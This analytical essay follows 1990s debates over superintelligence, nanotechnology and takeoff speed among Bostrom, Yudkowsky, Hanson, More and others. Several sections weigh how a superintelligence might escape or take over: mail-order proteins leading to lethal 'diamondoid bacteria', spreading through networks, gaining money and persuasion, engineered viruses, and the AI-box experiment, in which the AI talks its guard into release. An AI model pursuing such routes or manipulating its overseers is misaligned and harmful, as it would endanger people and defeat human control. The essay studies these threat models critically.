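The argument in this direction begins with hardware. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the computing power of the brain by counting signals:

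$$10^{11} \text{ neurons} \times 5\times10^{3} \text{ synapses each} \times 10^{2} \text{ signals per second} \times 5 \text{ bits} = 2.5\times10^{17}$$

He rounded this to $10^{17}$ operations per second and regarded it as close to an upper limit, because large groups of neurons often fire together, repeating the same work. His lower figure, $10^{14}$, came from Hans Moravec, who had compared the retina with the computing a robot needs to find edges in an image, then scaled the result up to the whole brain.

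In *Nanosystems*, Drexler analysed computers that perform logic with tiny sliding rods. He calculated that they could carry out about $10^{16}$ instructions per second per watt, and that a compact machine with many processors could reach $10^{21}$ instructions per second. One such machine would match ten thousand brains by Bostrom's higher estimate and ten million by Moravec's. The figures also fit the sapphire block of 1986 fairly well. Running a brain a million times faster takes $10^{23}$ operations per second at the higher estimate. At the efficiency given in *Nanosystems*, that would require ten megawatts, and Drexler had allowed fifteen. An instruction is not quite the same as a signal at a synapse, but the margin is wide enough to absorb a considerable error. If nanocomputers work at all as Drexler calculated, they would provide enough computing power for a superintelligence.

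Bostrom's paper also implies that superintelligence could get its hardware without nanotechnology, which it mentions only in a note, as a longer-term possibility. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed $1.5\times10^{12}$ operations per second. Bostrom estimated that if speeds kept doubling every twelve to eighteen months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and his own figure of $10^{17}$ between 2015 and 2024. He was right about the dates. The American supercomputer Summit passed $10^{17}$ floating-point operations per second in 2018 with conventional chips. Nanotechnology would make that much computing very cheap and very small, but it wasn't needed to reach that speed.

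More powerful hardware would still need intelligent software to run on it. Alexander Chislenko, another of the symposium's commenters, argued that if researchers can now model the intelligence of a small insect, having a million times the memory and speed in forty years will only let them model many very fast insects. Anything better would need better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent or some automatic process would have to evolve.

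Bostrom answered that a brainlike machine could learn most of what it needed. Besides hardware, it would need the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input, which was easy to provide. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that scientists were not far from knowing them. The initial structure worried him more because each human ability might depend on its own complicated inborn wiring, though he thought the evidence suggested otherwise. In the symposium comment, he guessed that with adequate hardware, methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms would succeed within perhaps a few years, but he admitted he couldn't be sure.

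Later events support the guess better than the details. Bostrom doubted that backpropagation, the usual way of training a neural network by tracing its errors back through the connections, would work for more than a few thousand neurons. Researchers now use it to train networks with many billions of connections. Greater computing power is a large part of why they succeeded, but they also needed new network designs and huge collections of human writing and pictures, which faster chips alone could not provide. Chislenko's warning therefore still has some force, because even if a nanocomputer could try out a billion candidate minds, somebody would have to supply a test to identify the better ones.

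Uploading was supposed to avoid the software problem. Drexler proposed that machines the size of viruses could examine a brain cell by cell, and that engineers could then build artificial neurons and connect them in the same pattern. He argued that nobody would have to understand how the brain thinks in order to reproduce it, just as a photocopier can copy a page without reading it, and he said this approach "seems guaranteed to work". Vinge liked uploading for a similar reason, since it avoids most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. Bostrom saw it as a fallback. If the software proved very hard to write, the first superintelligences might be uploads of outstanding people, running faster than any living brain. If uploading failed as well, he wrote, the singularity would have to wait. In *What is Transhumanism?* he wrote that uploading would probably require mature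 nanotechnology. No other technology was expected to make uploading possible, whereas ordinary computing had alternatives to nanotechnology.

"Guaranteed" is too strong, because a wiring diagram leaves out much of what each cell is doing. Biologists published a nearly complete map of the 302 neurons in a small roundworm in 1986, and forty years later nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, made a more general objection in *Against Transhumanism* (2016). Engineers keep a computer's logic separate from the physics of its transistors, so one can copy the logic and ignore the physics. Nothing in evolution required that separation in the brain, and molecules inside the cells may be processing information too. If Jones is right, an upload might need vastly more computing than Bostrom's $10^{17}$ operations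 per second. Nanocomputers could supply part of the difference, but nobody knows how much computing would be enough.

### Borrowed confidence

By 1998 the pair had become standard on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky (1998) wrote in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a message of 11 September, that rational debate about the Singularity came down to three things: how long human engineers could keep improving computers, how a *seed AI* (a program that rewrites itself to become more intelligent) would develop, and what technology superhuman minds would have, which he described as "nanotechnology and how it works".

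A week later, on 18 September, Yudkowsky admitted in a post (included in the selection by Finney and colleagues) that he relied on Drexler for the fast infrastructures behind his estimate of an hour to a year. He trusted Drexler because Drexler had a doctorate in nanotechnology and understood the molecular physics. If Drexler were to worry about whether anyone could program such fast computers, Yudkowsky would assure him that this seemed more probable than nanotechnology. Yudkowsky knew of nobody who understood every field well enough to project the whole curve, but the experts in each field seemed to think that theirs would not fail.

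This admission matches what Drexler had written twelve years before. Drexler was confident that engineers could build assemblers through protein design, but thought that true artificial intelligence would require new science and was therefore "beyond firm projection". Each man was more confident about his own half of the pair. Yudkowsky made the same observation about everyone in the debate in a King James parody posted the same day, writing that many had an amateur grasp of the other fields but each trusted his own most.

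Nobody could have checked all of this alone, so there is nothing wrong with relying on experts, but the pairing also depends on whether a very intelligent program with no assembler could get one quickly, and neither Drexler's nor Yudkowsky's expertise covered that. Drexler's physics concerns what molecular machines could do once they exist. Yudkowsky's computer science, if we take his word for it, concerns how soon a program could become more intelligent than its makers. Neither is a basis for estimating that the program would then need an hour or a year to get an assembler.

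### Proteins by mail order

Yudkowsky later tried to fill in the missing step. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in a book Bostrom co-edited, describes how an AI with only an internet connection might obtain nanotechnology. The AI first learns to predict protein folding well enough to design proteins for particular jobs. It emails the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which make the molecules and ship them by courier. It then pays someone to mix the vials, or tricks them into it. The proteins assemble into a crude molecular machine, something like a ribosome, which takes outside instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker beside the beaker. That machine builds a better one, and so on until the AI has full nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined that this might all take about a week once the AI could solve the folding problem.

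This is the route Drexler proposed in 1986, compressed from decades into days. Parts of it look much more plausible now than when Yudkowsky wrote it, since laboratories make DNA and proteins to order and AI systems predict and design protein structures. The later steps lack such support. Nobody has designed a set of proteins that assembles itself into a programmable builder, and Smalley doubted that enough reactions would work to get from soft proteins in water to stiff materials. The plan also assumes that every stage works on roughly the first attempt, because a single round of synthesis, delivery and mixing could take most of the week.

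In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky gave a shorter version in which the proteins lead to "diamondoid bacteria". These replicate using sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at the same moment. He presented this as a lower bound, since a real superintelligence would probably find something better. He also noted that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, but that this objection became less common after AlphaFold.

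A physicist who writes under the name titotal replied in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Titotal looked for laboratory work on building diamond structures by placing molecules mechanically, and found a very small field that had largely stalled before demonstrating its basic steps. Titotal argues that an AI could not replace the missing experiments with simulation, because reliable calculations of this chemistry take too much computing power and approximate ones must be corrected by experiment. This is a strong objection to the one-week timetable, but it has less force against scenarios in which an AI spends years on the experiments or uses proteins instead of diamond.

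Drexler later moved away from the picture of a single mind with a nanofactory. According to the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*, his more recent research has dealt with AI risk, and he developed an approach called Comprehensive AI Services. It treats advanced AI as a large collection of systems that each do a limited task, which is closer to the automated engineering he described in 1986 than to what Yudkowsky had in mind.

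Yudkowsky also came to rely on nanotechnology less. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that nobody can predict which method a superintelligence would use to defeat humanity, much as a weak chess player can't predict the moves a champion will use to win. In the book's story of how it might happen, an AI gets money and computing power over the internet, works through people and ordinary biological laboratories, and releases an engineered virus. Advanced molecular machines appear only late in the story, when people already depend on the AI and can no longer stop it.

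## What could a superintelligence do without nanotechnology?

A superintelligence without an assembler would have to work through people and ordinary machinery, perhaps for only a few months but possibly for many years. Bostrom thought it might still change important features of the world very quickly. Max More, who expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", made the fullest case at the 1998 symposium that it would not.

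### More's argument

More questioned two assumptions he found in Vinge's essay. One was that superintelligence would quickly follow the first human-level machine. He had no doubt that someone would eventually build such a machine, but he saw no reason why it should then rapidly improve its own design. Cognitive scientists have human-level intelligence too, and they have not yet made anything smarter than themselves. He argued that running the machine faster would not change much, because a community of people can match one fast thinker by dividing the work. Without better ideas about intelligence, enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

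Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised, and answered it with a simple model. An AI's intelligence depends on its computing power and on how efficiently its code uses that power. A more intelligent program can make its code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. This process continues if each gain leads to another at least as large, but stalls if the gains shrink. Yudkowsky conceded that minds might stall at exactly the human level, since nearly all humans are about equally intelligent. He doubted it, because people have never been able to rewrite their own brains. He guessed that a program would stall earlier, before it understood its own design, and then jump well past human intelligence. If it did stall near the human level, he thought it would stay there for ten years at most. Nobody in 1998 had a program they could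 use to measure these gains, and Yudkowsky admitted that More could be right.

More's other target was the assumption that everything changes within days or weeks once a superintelligence exists. His argument here applies even if the jump in intelligence is sudden:

1. To change the world, a superintelligence has to do more than think. It needs plenty of money, and it needs the cooperation of people, companies and other machines.
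2. Those partners work at their own speed. Somebody has to run the experiments and wait for the results, and companies have to reorganise before they can use new ideas.
3. A superintelligence will therefore work mostly at the pace of the slower organisations around it, and will speed up the whole economy only a little at a time.
4. Full-blown nanotechnology and robotics could remove much of the delay, but only if they appear before the superintelligence does.

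His evidence came from business computing. Companies used computers for decades before productivity gains began to show, because they first had to redesign the way they worked. He added that one superintelligence, or a few, would not speed up the economy much, and that even a very advanced one would face billions of people and companies that were themselves using better and better technology.

The example from business is weaker than it looks. It concerns old companies that fitted a new tool into old routines, whereas a superintelligence could set up new companies with no routines to change. More also described the slower organisations as "dominant", but whether they would remain so is the point in dispute. His argument implies a limit on how fast the world would change, but it doesn't establish who would end up in control. An agent that made better decisions than everyone else for twenty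 years might come to own a great deal, even if the economy never grew unusually fast. A slow transition would, however, give other people time to notice what is happening and respond.

Yudkowsky did not dispute the fourth step. He expected the AI's sudden rise to stop only when the AI was intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", such as nanotechnology or quantum computing. He and More could therefore agree that a superintelligence would be slow without such tools, but they disagreed about how long it would take to get them.

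Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commenters, thought that companies were already superhuman minds of a sort. He remarked in one of his posts in the selection by Finney and colleagues that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, though companies make both. He also described how the economy had turned itself into a huge war machine in the 1940s and then dissolved it. A superintelligence that tried to take over would have to beat organisations like these.

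But on some tasks a crowd can't match a genius. Dividing the labour helps a great deal with building an airliner, but much less with finding one brilliant idea. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. He won, although it took him four months and he found it very hard work.

### Physical power and other people

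Benford's comment was shorter and more combative than More's. He expected a small group to pass through the Singularity while most of humanity hardly noticed. He thought the group would still have to protect its supplies from "outraged humanity", because envy is eternal. He also expected breakdowns and failures of power and support to act as a "resistive term", a physics phrase for something like friction that keeps a quantity from growing without limit. His comment ended with the objection about physical power that Vinge had answered.

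On 7 September Nielsen quoted the whole comment on the list under Benford's name and discussed it point by point. He found it useful for the idea that an individual and a large group can pass through the Singularity on different timescales. One mind might far surpass humanity in an afternoon while the cities and power grids around it stayed the same for years. He was less impressed by the resistive term, because a superintelligence might find a way around every obstacle, or an interruption might be only temporary. He wrote that he wasn't sure what the last sentence meant. Vinge said it was the only point on which he disagreed with Benford.

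Benford's last sentence makes good sense because a computer needs someone to generate its electricity, keep its cooling running, and make replacement chips in factories that depend on suppliers in many countries. A superintelligence that could not do this work itself would need the people who did. But this would give people much power over it only if they acted together. It would not depend on any particular electricity company, and if one refused to sell, another might want the business. Similarly, governments need taxpayers to survive but are little affected when a single taxpayer refuses to pay.

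Yudkowsky made fun of this view in his King James parody, writing that science-fiction authors had seen the government "screw up the space program" and so naturally expected a lack of infrastructure to defeat a superintelligence. This may explain why Benford held the view, but it does not address his argument.

Members of the list had discussed the same dependence two years earlier. In a message that Dan Clemmensen quoted in September 1996, Eric Watt Forste pointed out that a superintelligence as such "can only compute". To do anything else, it would have to build a vast network of sensors and motors. Forste thought it might also value the human species, which has considerable computing power of its own. Clemmensen was less hopeful. He thought a superintelligence might destroy people without wishing to harm them, as a trivial side effect of something else it was doing.

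In his comment for the symposium, Nielsen considered whether a superintelligence would want power over people. He defined a *Dominant AI* as one that seizes control of every area where humans consider their dominance important. A *Limited AI* might be just as intelligent but would dominate only a niche that humans do not seriously occupy. He noted that Richard Feynman, a brilliant physicist, never ran for President, and that humans and bacteria both have good claims to be the dominant species on Earth. He thought it highly questionable that a Dominant AI would arrive within a few decades.

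The distinction between being able to take control and wanting to is useful, but the examples are less convincing. Feynman had no use for the presidency, but he needed food, a salary and a laboratory. Similarly, a superintelligence with almost any large project would need energy and materials that people also use. Humans have no wish to dominate bacteria in general, but we kill billions of them when they get into our kitchens. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. He added that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in the same places as us.

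Nielsen also argued that science can already identify some limits on any AI. Computer scientists have proved that no efficient method exists for solving a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, even on a quantum computer, so a superintelligence would need an impractically long time to solve even modestly sized cases. We can infer little from this about a struggle for power, though, because the winner would need only better solutions than its opponents could find, not perfect ones.

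### Hanson's economic objection

Robin Hanson thought that uploaded and sped-up humans would probably exist within a century and would bring spurts of economic growth. But he disputed that smarter minds would lead to ever faster progress.

Suppose an engineer repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1 percent smarter. If the task stays equally hard, each round takes less time than the last, and the engineer's intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. Hanson expected the task to become harder, because engineers make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so extra years of study eventually add less. Factory workers improve quickly when they are new to a job and slowly after that. Average IQ scores had risen for most of a century, but at a steady rate. Better computers had made chip designers far more capable, but chips had also become harder to design, so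 Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, had not sped up.

He also distinguished between a jump in output and faster growth. If the world economy is growing by 3 percent a year and cheap machine intelligence makes everything twice as productive, output doubles, which would normally take about 23 years. People would notice that jump, but it wouldn't be an explosion, because if nothing else has changed, the economy goes back to growing by 3 percent a year.

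The weak point is the condition that nothing else has changed. If the machines do research, or if their owners can spend the profits directly on more machine workers, the growth rate itself may rise. Hanson knew this, and his *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) described two ways an economy can grow. In the familiar slow mode, people's preference for spending now over saving limits investment. In the fast mode, investment pays so well that only total wealth limits it. Based on historical trends, he thought the change to the fast mode might come in about a century and a half. He later wrote in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, that human-level machine intelligence could bring a bigger break than either farming or industry had. Hanson's objection was to the idea that one mind could produce explosive growth by improving itself, not to explosive growth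 as such.

On the list, Hanson argued that Vinge's most radical claim was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become incomprehensible to us in a billion years, but Vinge thought it would probably take only a few years. Hanson read him as claiming that progress speeds up when processors do. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although the human brain had not become any faster. He added that computers had since become enormously faster without much effect on the rate of progress.

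Hal Finney replied that the second fact might show only that computers still did too small a share of the world's thinking. If computers together became thousands or millions of times more powerful than all human brains, and their methods were as good, problem-solving ability might increase as much. Hanson answered that even then the economy might double only every two years or so, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough to be Vinge's scenario.

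Economic growth without nanotechnology might well be fast enough to decide who holds power. Suppose two countries begin with equal economies, and one doubles its output every two years while the other grows by 3 percent a year. After ten years, the first economy is 32 times its original size and the second about 1.34 times, making the first nearly 24 times as large as the second. This gap could matter without anything incomprehensible happening, but it would have to persist. That would require the second country to fail to buy or copy whatever the first one had.

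### Why the doublings add up to four years

Yudkowsky first described the scenario in which computing power becomes infinite after four years in a reply to Hanson. In November 1996 Hanson suggested that smarter beings might take longer to improve themselves, because the task might get harder faster than they got smarter. Yudkowsky answered the same day that they didn't even need to get smarter. They only needed "recursive Moore's Law", in which each doubling of computing power takes two years of the researchers' own time, and so less calendar time than the one before. He claimed that this would be enough for any task, however its difficulty increased.

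A small change to the calculation shows that this is wrong. Suppose that each doubling takes $k$ times as much thought as the one before. After $n$ doublings, the next one takes $2k^n$ years of the researchers' own time. But they now think $2^n$ times as fast, so it takes $2(k/2)^n$ years on the calendar. As long as $k$ is less than 2, the total is

$$2 + 2\left(\tfrac{k}{2}\right) + 2\left(\tfrac{k}{2}\right)^2 + \dots = \frac{4}{2-k} \text{ years}.$$

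Yudkowsky assumed that every doubling is equally hard, so that $k = 1$, and got a limit of four years. If each doubling takes 50% more thought than the last, $k = 1.5$ and the limit is eight years. At $k = 2$, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two calendar years, as under Moore's law. If $k$ is larger than that, progress slows down. The finite limit therefore depends on the assumption, implicit in the phrase about the researchers' own time, that the work gets harder more slowly than the researchers speed up.

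On 18 September 1998, Hanson challenged the assumption on historical grounds. If computers improve in proportion to all human thinking, he wrote, they should have improved faster as the population tripled after 1930, but they had not. If only the thinking of hardware researchers counts, growth in their numbers should have shortened the doubling time, but he did not believe it had. He asked whether anyone on the list had figures.

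In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that keeping up Moore's law took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Hanson was right that the work had become much harder. But an eighteenfold increase over some twenty doublings is only about 15 percent more effort per doubling, or $k \approx 1.15$. With that value, the series still adds up to a little under five years. On these figures, rising difficulty alone would not have stopped Yudkowsky's scenario.

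The two men's examples also differ in that Hanson imagined more researchers, while Yudkowsky imagined faster ones. Doubling the number of people doesn't always halve the time a job takes, because some steps have to follow others. One person who thinks twice as fast can do those steps in half the time if they consist only of thinking.

Hardware research also requires somebody to make and test the new chips, and in practice to build new factories. Suppose each doubling of computing power initially takes two years, with 21 months of thinking and three of waiting, and only the thinking gets faster. Ten doublings then take about six years, compared with twenty at the ordinary rate. After that, each doubling still takes about three months, so computing power never becomes infinite. If waiting takes up 12 of the original 24 months, ten doublings take about twelve years, and progress can never be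 more than twice as fast as before. These figures illustrate More's argument, which is a much stronger objection to the scenario than Hanson's historical argument.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that the scenario was an illustration and described the least that could happen. It left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He argued that once technology can improve intelligence, the historical rate of human progress is no longer a guide, because positive feedback accelerates change and pushes it to extremes. A week earlier, he had made positive feedback one of the principles of his own version of the Singularity. But positive feedback does not always produce an explosion. Money in a savings account also grows by positive feedback, and the formula above has feedback at every value of $k$ but an explosion only when $k$ is below 2.

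Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and test the next, and could probably not have designed the latest chips without computers. He expected this to continue as computers took over more of the thinking, but saw no reason for the growth to become explosive. In 1996 another poster had made the familiar complaint that new software uses up the speed of new hardware, so his current computer took far longer to start than his old one.

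In 2026, AI systems do much more of the work of improving AI than they did in 1998, writing software and helping run experiments for the people who build their successors. Software can also improve without waiting for new factories, which is why Yudkowsky cared more about programs that rewrite themselves than about Moore's law. But the experiments need computing time, people still make many of the decisions, and researchers have not settled whether the process can sustain itself. As in 1998, the answer depends on how quickly the work gets harder and how much of it consists of waiting.

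### Networks, money and persuasion

A superintelligence might not need a fast-growing economy if it could take control of what already existed, and computer networks were the most obvious place to start. Vinge had proposed in 1993 that a large network might itself become superhumanly intelligent. Yudkowsky thought that a program that understood its own design could spread into the Internet. In his post of 18 September, he claimed that he could create a transhuman mind in about ten years using a substantial fraction of the Internet of the day, and that humanity had passed the point of no return in 1996.

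Access to a network would give a program more computing power, places to hide and contact with millions of people. It could also interfere with connected banks, factories and power stations. But Yudkowsky treated the whole Internet as an upper limit on the program's power, at least until it could design better circuits, help with nanotechnology or solve protein folding. People would still own the computers and pay for the electricity, and they could switch off any machines they knew the program was using.

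Breaking into those computers now looks like one of the easier steps. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has found that these systems are increasingly able to carry out long attacks on simulated networks with little human help. That supports Yudkowsky's expectation that a program could spread, but it does not show how long the program could keep control of the machines once their owners noticed.

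A superintelligence with money could buy computers instead of stealing them. In February 1998 someone on the list described how this might begin. A person with good intelligence amplification earns enough to buy better equipment, uses it to earn more, and leaves a slightly less bright neighbour further and further behind. Philip Witham replied that the market economy is a powerful equalising force, citing the growth of personal computers. He had a point about equipment that anyone can buy, but it would not apply to an owner who kept the best equipment off the market and sold only what it produced.

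A superintelligent trader that began with a million dollars and doubled its money every month would have about a trillion dollars after twenty months. Long before then, it would have trouble finding anyone to take the other side of its trades. It would also need people to open its accounts and sign its contracts, and courts and police to protect what it had bought. A frightened government could freeze its money within hours.

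Dan Clemmensen imagined a superintelligence that would avoid some of these difficulties. In May 1998 he wrote that the first one would very likely be a partnership between one human and a computer. It could improve its computer half so quickly that he saw no reason to expect a second superintelligence before the first had taken over the world. He had described several routes in an April 1996 essay, which Broderick (2002) later reposted for him in *Paths to the Singularity*. When he wrote the essay, he thought such a partnership would need new equipment, but he soon changed his mind. The partnership would have hands, a legal name and a bank account from the start, but it would still need other people to sell it things, and its human half could be arrested.

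Persuasion could make up for many of these weaknesses, since a superintelligence that can talk people into helping does not need to own their factories. Good's advice-giving machine of 1962 and Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner both relied on persuasion. Neither writer offered evidence about how persuasive a mind can become, and more intelligence may not help much with a listener determined to say no.

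In 2002, Yudkowsky began testing whether an AI could talk a person into releasing it. In what he called the AI-box experiment, he played an AI that could communicate only by text, and a volunteer played a guard who had said beforehand that nothing would persuade him to let the AI out. They talked for at least two hours. The first two guards let him out, and he later won one game and lost two against people who had put up thousands of dollars. Three wins out of five is striking for a human player, but the guards knew that it was a game, and outsiders can't judge how he won because he never published the conversations.

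There is now better evidence from large experiments, some of them involving the UK's AI Security Institute, in which people changed their political opinions after short conversations with AI systems. Recent systems have performed at least as well as skilled human persuaders. Still, keeping thousands of people working on a project for years while rivals and governments try to talk them out of it is harder than moving someone's opinion by a few points on a scale. But a superintelligence with money would not have to convince its workers of anything remarkable, since most people who make parts for a machine never ask what the machine is for.

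### Factories, laboratories and fast uploads

Hans Moravec gave the most practical account of how machines would come to handle physical objects. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec (1995) wrote that a computer running a billion instructions per second would be just enough for a mobile robot to make a rough map of its surroundings. When the robot stood still, the same computer could find particular objects and control an arm precisely. He expected such "universal" robots to work first in factories, warehouses and offices, with programs that their owners could download for each job.

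Robots like these would remove the need for human workers, but not quickly. As Gubrud had noted, a fully automated industry could reproduce itself without assemblers. If it began with a thousandth of the world's factories and doubled every year, it would catch up with the rest in about ten years, assuming the rest didn't grow. Ten doublings of Drexler's replicators would take less than three hours. The ten years would begin only when robots could do every job in the chain, from mining ore to repairing one another. Many factories and warehouses use robots in 2026, but no country has an industry that can run and rebuild itself without people.

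Vinge's essay presents biotechnology as a way to improve the human intellect. If that means changing embryos, it is the slowest route, because the improved children would take about twenty years to grow up. Biotechnology is more frightening as a means to power, because a superintelligence could design a virus and get human laboratories to make the parts, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 story. It would need only a few human helpers, who might not know what they were making.

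A superintelligence could use a virus, like gray goo, to destroy much more easily than to rule. Benford's point about dependence applies here. A superintelligence that killed most of humanity before it had robots would also kill the people who ran its power stations, and would soon stop working. It might do better to threaten a plague, or to release a mild one and sell the cure, but both plans would leave people alive and in charge of the electricity.

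Even the sceptics took fast uploads seriously. Bostrom had treated them as a fallback, and Hanson expected them within a century. Hanson thought the great economic change would come from copying, because people take decades to raise and train a new worker, while a computer could copy a trained one as fast as somebody could pay for the hardware. A million uploads running a thousand times faster than a brain would do as much thinking in a year as a billion people. Max More accepted that millions of such minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", but he still did not expect a sudden break with the past.

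Bostrom thought that scanning a brain to upload it would probably require nanotechnology. If engineers found another way, uploads, unlike a newly written program, would already know how companies, governments and other people behave. They would also have old friends and perhaps a legal claim to their old property. But they would need people to supply their electricity and build their computers. At a thousand times normal speed, a week's wait for a part would feel like nineteen years, so they would have a strong reason to replace the people they were waiting for.

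## Would the first group with nanotechnology have kept its lead?

Drexler expected one government or alliance to build assemblers well before anyone else, while Gubrud expected several countries to build them at almost the same time. In August and September 1997, members of the Extropians list debated the cases in between, asking whether a group with a slight lead would pull further ahead or the others would catch up. They had no data, but they gave fuller reasons than Drexler or Gubrud had, and one or two changed their minds.

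The discussion began on 18 August, when Bostrom (1997), in *Hanson antiproliferation method?*, asked the list, and Hanson in particular, how best to deal with the spread of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. He worried that early nanotechnology might let someone kill everybody on Earth before any singularity. He had heard people defend a right to own a nuclear weapon, which he thought absurd because one bomb could kill more than a million people and probably more than one person in a million would use it, so nobody would survive. He suggested a world government and asked whether anyone had a better idea.

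The conversation soon turned to gray goo and possible defences against it. On 25 August, Hal Finney predicted that hostile and defending replicators would fight over a band of "war zones", with fairly stable regions between them. Bostrom answered the next day that this seemed to assume that "the first nanopower won't obtain world dominion", which he found very dubious. By a nanopower he meant a state or other group with advanced nanotechnology. If the first one took over the world, nobody would be left to fight it.

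### Feynman's ladder of materials

Carl Feynman, a software engineer and the son of the physicist Richard Feynman, disagreed. He began his reply of 27 August in *Goo prophylaxis* (Feynman, 1997) by remarking that there are already nanopowers. He meant living things, which he called our present-day nanotechnology.

In what Feynman called the standard scenario, somebody goes quickly from today's technology to diamondoid machines. He accepted that an army or an immune system would then have as much chance as a bear against a helicopter gunship. Life is efficient and abundant, but it is also sloppy, weak, slow to reproduce and hard to reprogram. Diamondoid machines would use a lot of energy, but they would be strong, precise, fast and easy to reprogram. However, Feynman did not expect engineers to make the jump in one step. Every plan he had seen for a first assembler produced something far from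 diamondoid, which engineers would then use to build a slightly better assembler.

He thought the improvement had to be gradual because of stiffness. A floppy assembler cannot place parts precisely enough to make tightly bonded materials, and those are the stiff ones. So it takes a stiff assembler to make a stiffer assembler. Feynman proposed a ladder of five materials, most of them with names he made up:

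| Material | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Nylonoid | Protein, which resembles nylon in its chemistry, strength and stiffness |
| Kevlaroid | Unbranched chains with the same kind of bond as protein, but with one degree of freedom where protein has two |
| Quartzoid | Strongly cross-linked ceramics, assembled in solution from metal oxides and organic side chains |
| Sapphireoid | Similar ceramics, mostly aluminium oxide, assembled in a vacuum without the organic parts |
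| Diamondoid | Stiff, diamond-like carbon |

Feynman expected nanotechnology to progress through kevlaroid, quartzoid and sapphireoid machines to diamondoid ones, with machines made of each material building the first machines of the next. He thought each stage would be very valuable in itself and would take thousands of "genius-years" to reach from the one before. A genius-year, he later explained, meant a year of work by a good scientist or engineer. He concluded that nobody would go through all the stages alone and in secret. By the time somebody had diamondoid weapons, the world would have years of experience of fighting with weapons made of the earlier materials.

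The argument from stiffness is sensible, but Feynman did not explain how an assembler would take any of these steps. The step from quartzoid to sapphireoid, where the work moves from a liquid to a vacuum, may be the hardest, because it is close to what Smalley asked Drexler to explain in 2003. Engineers might also be able to skip some of the steps. An atomic-force microscope is already made of stiff materials, so a project that started with one would not have to begin with protein, but the microscope would be far too slow to manufacture anything in bulk.

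### A million bits

Bostrom replied the same day. He separated the question of whether nanotechnology would mature slowly from the question of whether a world with several powers could remain stable if it did. On the first, he asked why each stage should need thousands of genius-years. Drexler had already produced some nice designs, so the design work seemed fairly tractable to him, and engineers mainly lacked molecular tools. He also thought that each advance would help the power that made it to pull further ahead.

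Feynman joked in his reply on 28 August that Bostrom must be "a philosopher or something", and said he had clearly never done any engineering. The smallest self-reproducing thing Feynman knew of, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, seemed to need about a million bits of information, and he doubted that an artificial replicator could manage with much less. He reckoned that a car or a medium-sized program contains about as much information, and that getting from no experience of cars to a reasonably effective one had taken at least thousands of genius-years. IBM's operating system OS/360, the first program he knew of that was longer than a million bits, had taken 5,000 person-years, not counting the earlier research that made such a project possible.

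The figure for the bacterium is about right. Its DNA has roughly 580,000 letters, and each letter is one of four, which takes two bits to specify, for a total of 1.16 million bits. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with a stripped-down, synthetic genome of 531,000 letters, or about 1.06 million bits. They did not know the function of about a third of its genes, though they had found that the cell could not grow properly without them.

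Feynman's estimate of the labour is less reliable. OS/360 had about a million lines of code, which would make it tens of millions of bits long. If effort were proportional to length, a million bits of it would have taken a few hundred person-years at most, not 5,000. The number of bits is also a poor guide to difficulty. A programmer today can write a million bits of ordinary software, which is only 125 kilobytes, within a few years, because the computer, the language and most of the techniques already exist. The first engineers to design a replicator would have none of these. Feynman's better evidence is the long history of research behind the first cars and the first large programs, although it does not give a number.

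Feynman had two more objections. The first was that simulation is not enough, because reality always holds surprises. A program can be simulated perfectly, since running it is the same as simulating it, but nobody can simulate the world in which people will use it. In his own current software project, 26 percent of the code imitated the demands of real users, and he still fully expected bugs. The second was that progress was slow. He called Drexler and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who also designed molecular machinery, two very smart men who had worked for years and produced some bearings, a transmission, a logic array and a positioning platform. At that rate, he wrote, a complete assembler would take about a millennium.

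### Does the first replicator have to be good?

Bostrom answered that Feynman had compared the replicator with the wrong things. Bacteria, cars and commercial programs must be fairly well optimised to survive competition, whereas the first replicator would only have to be useful and able to copy itself. His example came from Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. He believed someone had built a universal computer in it. The computer was huge, but designing it was far from a thousand-year task, because identical parts combine into larger identical parts, and at each level the designer can ignore the details below.

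Curt Adams, another member of the list, pointed out that nobody had built a self-replicating system in Life. Conway had only proved that one was possible. Bostrom was surprised and asked for references. He had the facts wrong, but later work gave his argument some support. Paul Rendell completed a working Turing machine in Life in 2000, and in 2010 Andrew Wade built a pattern that copies itself. Each project was essentially the work of one determined person.

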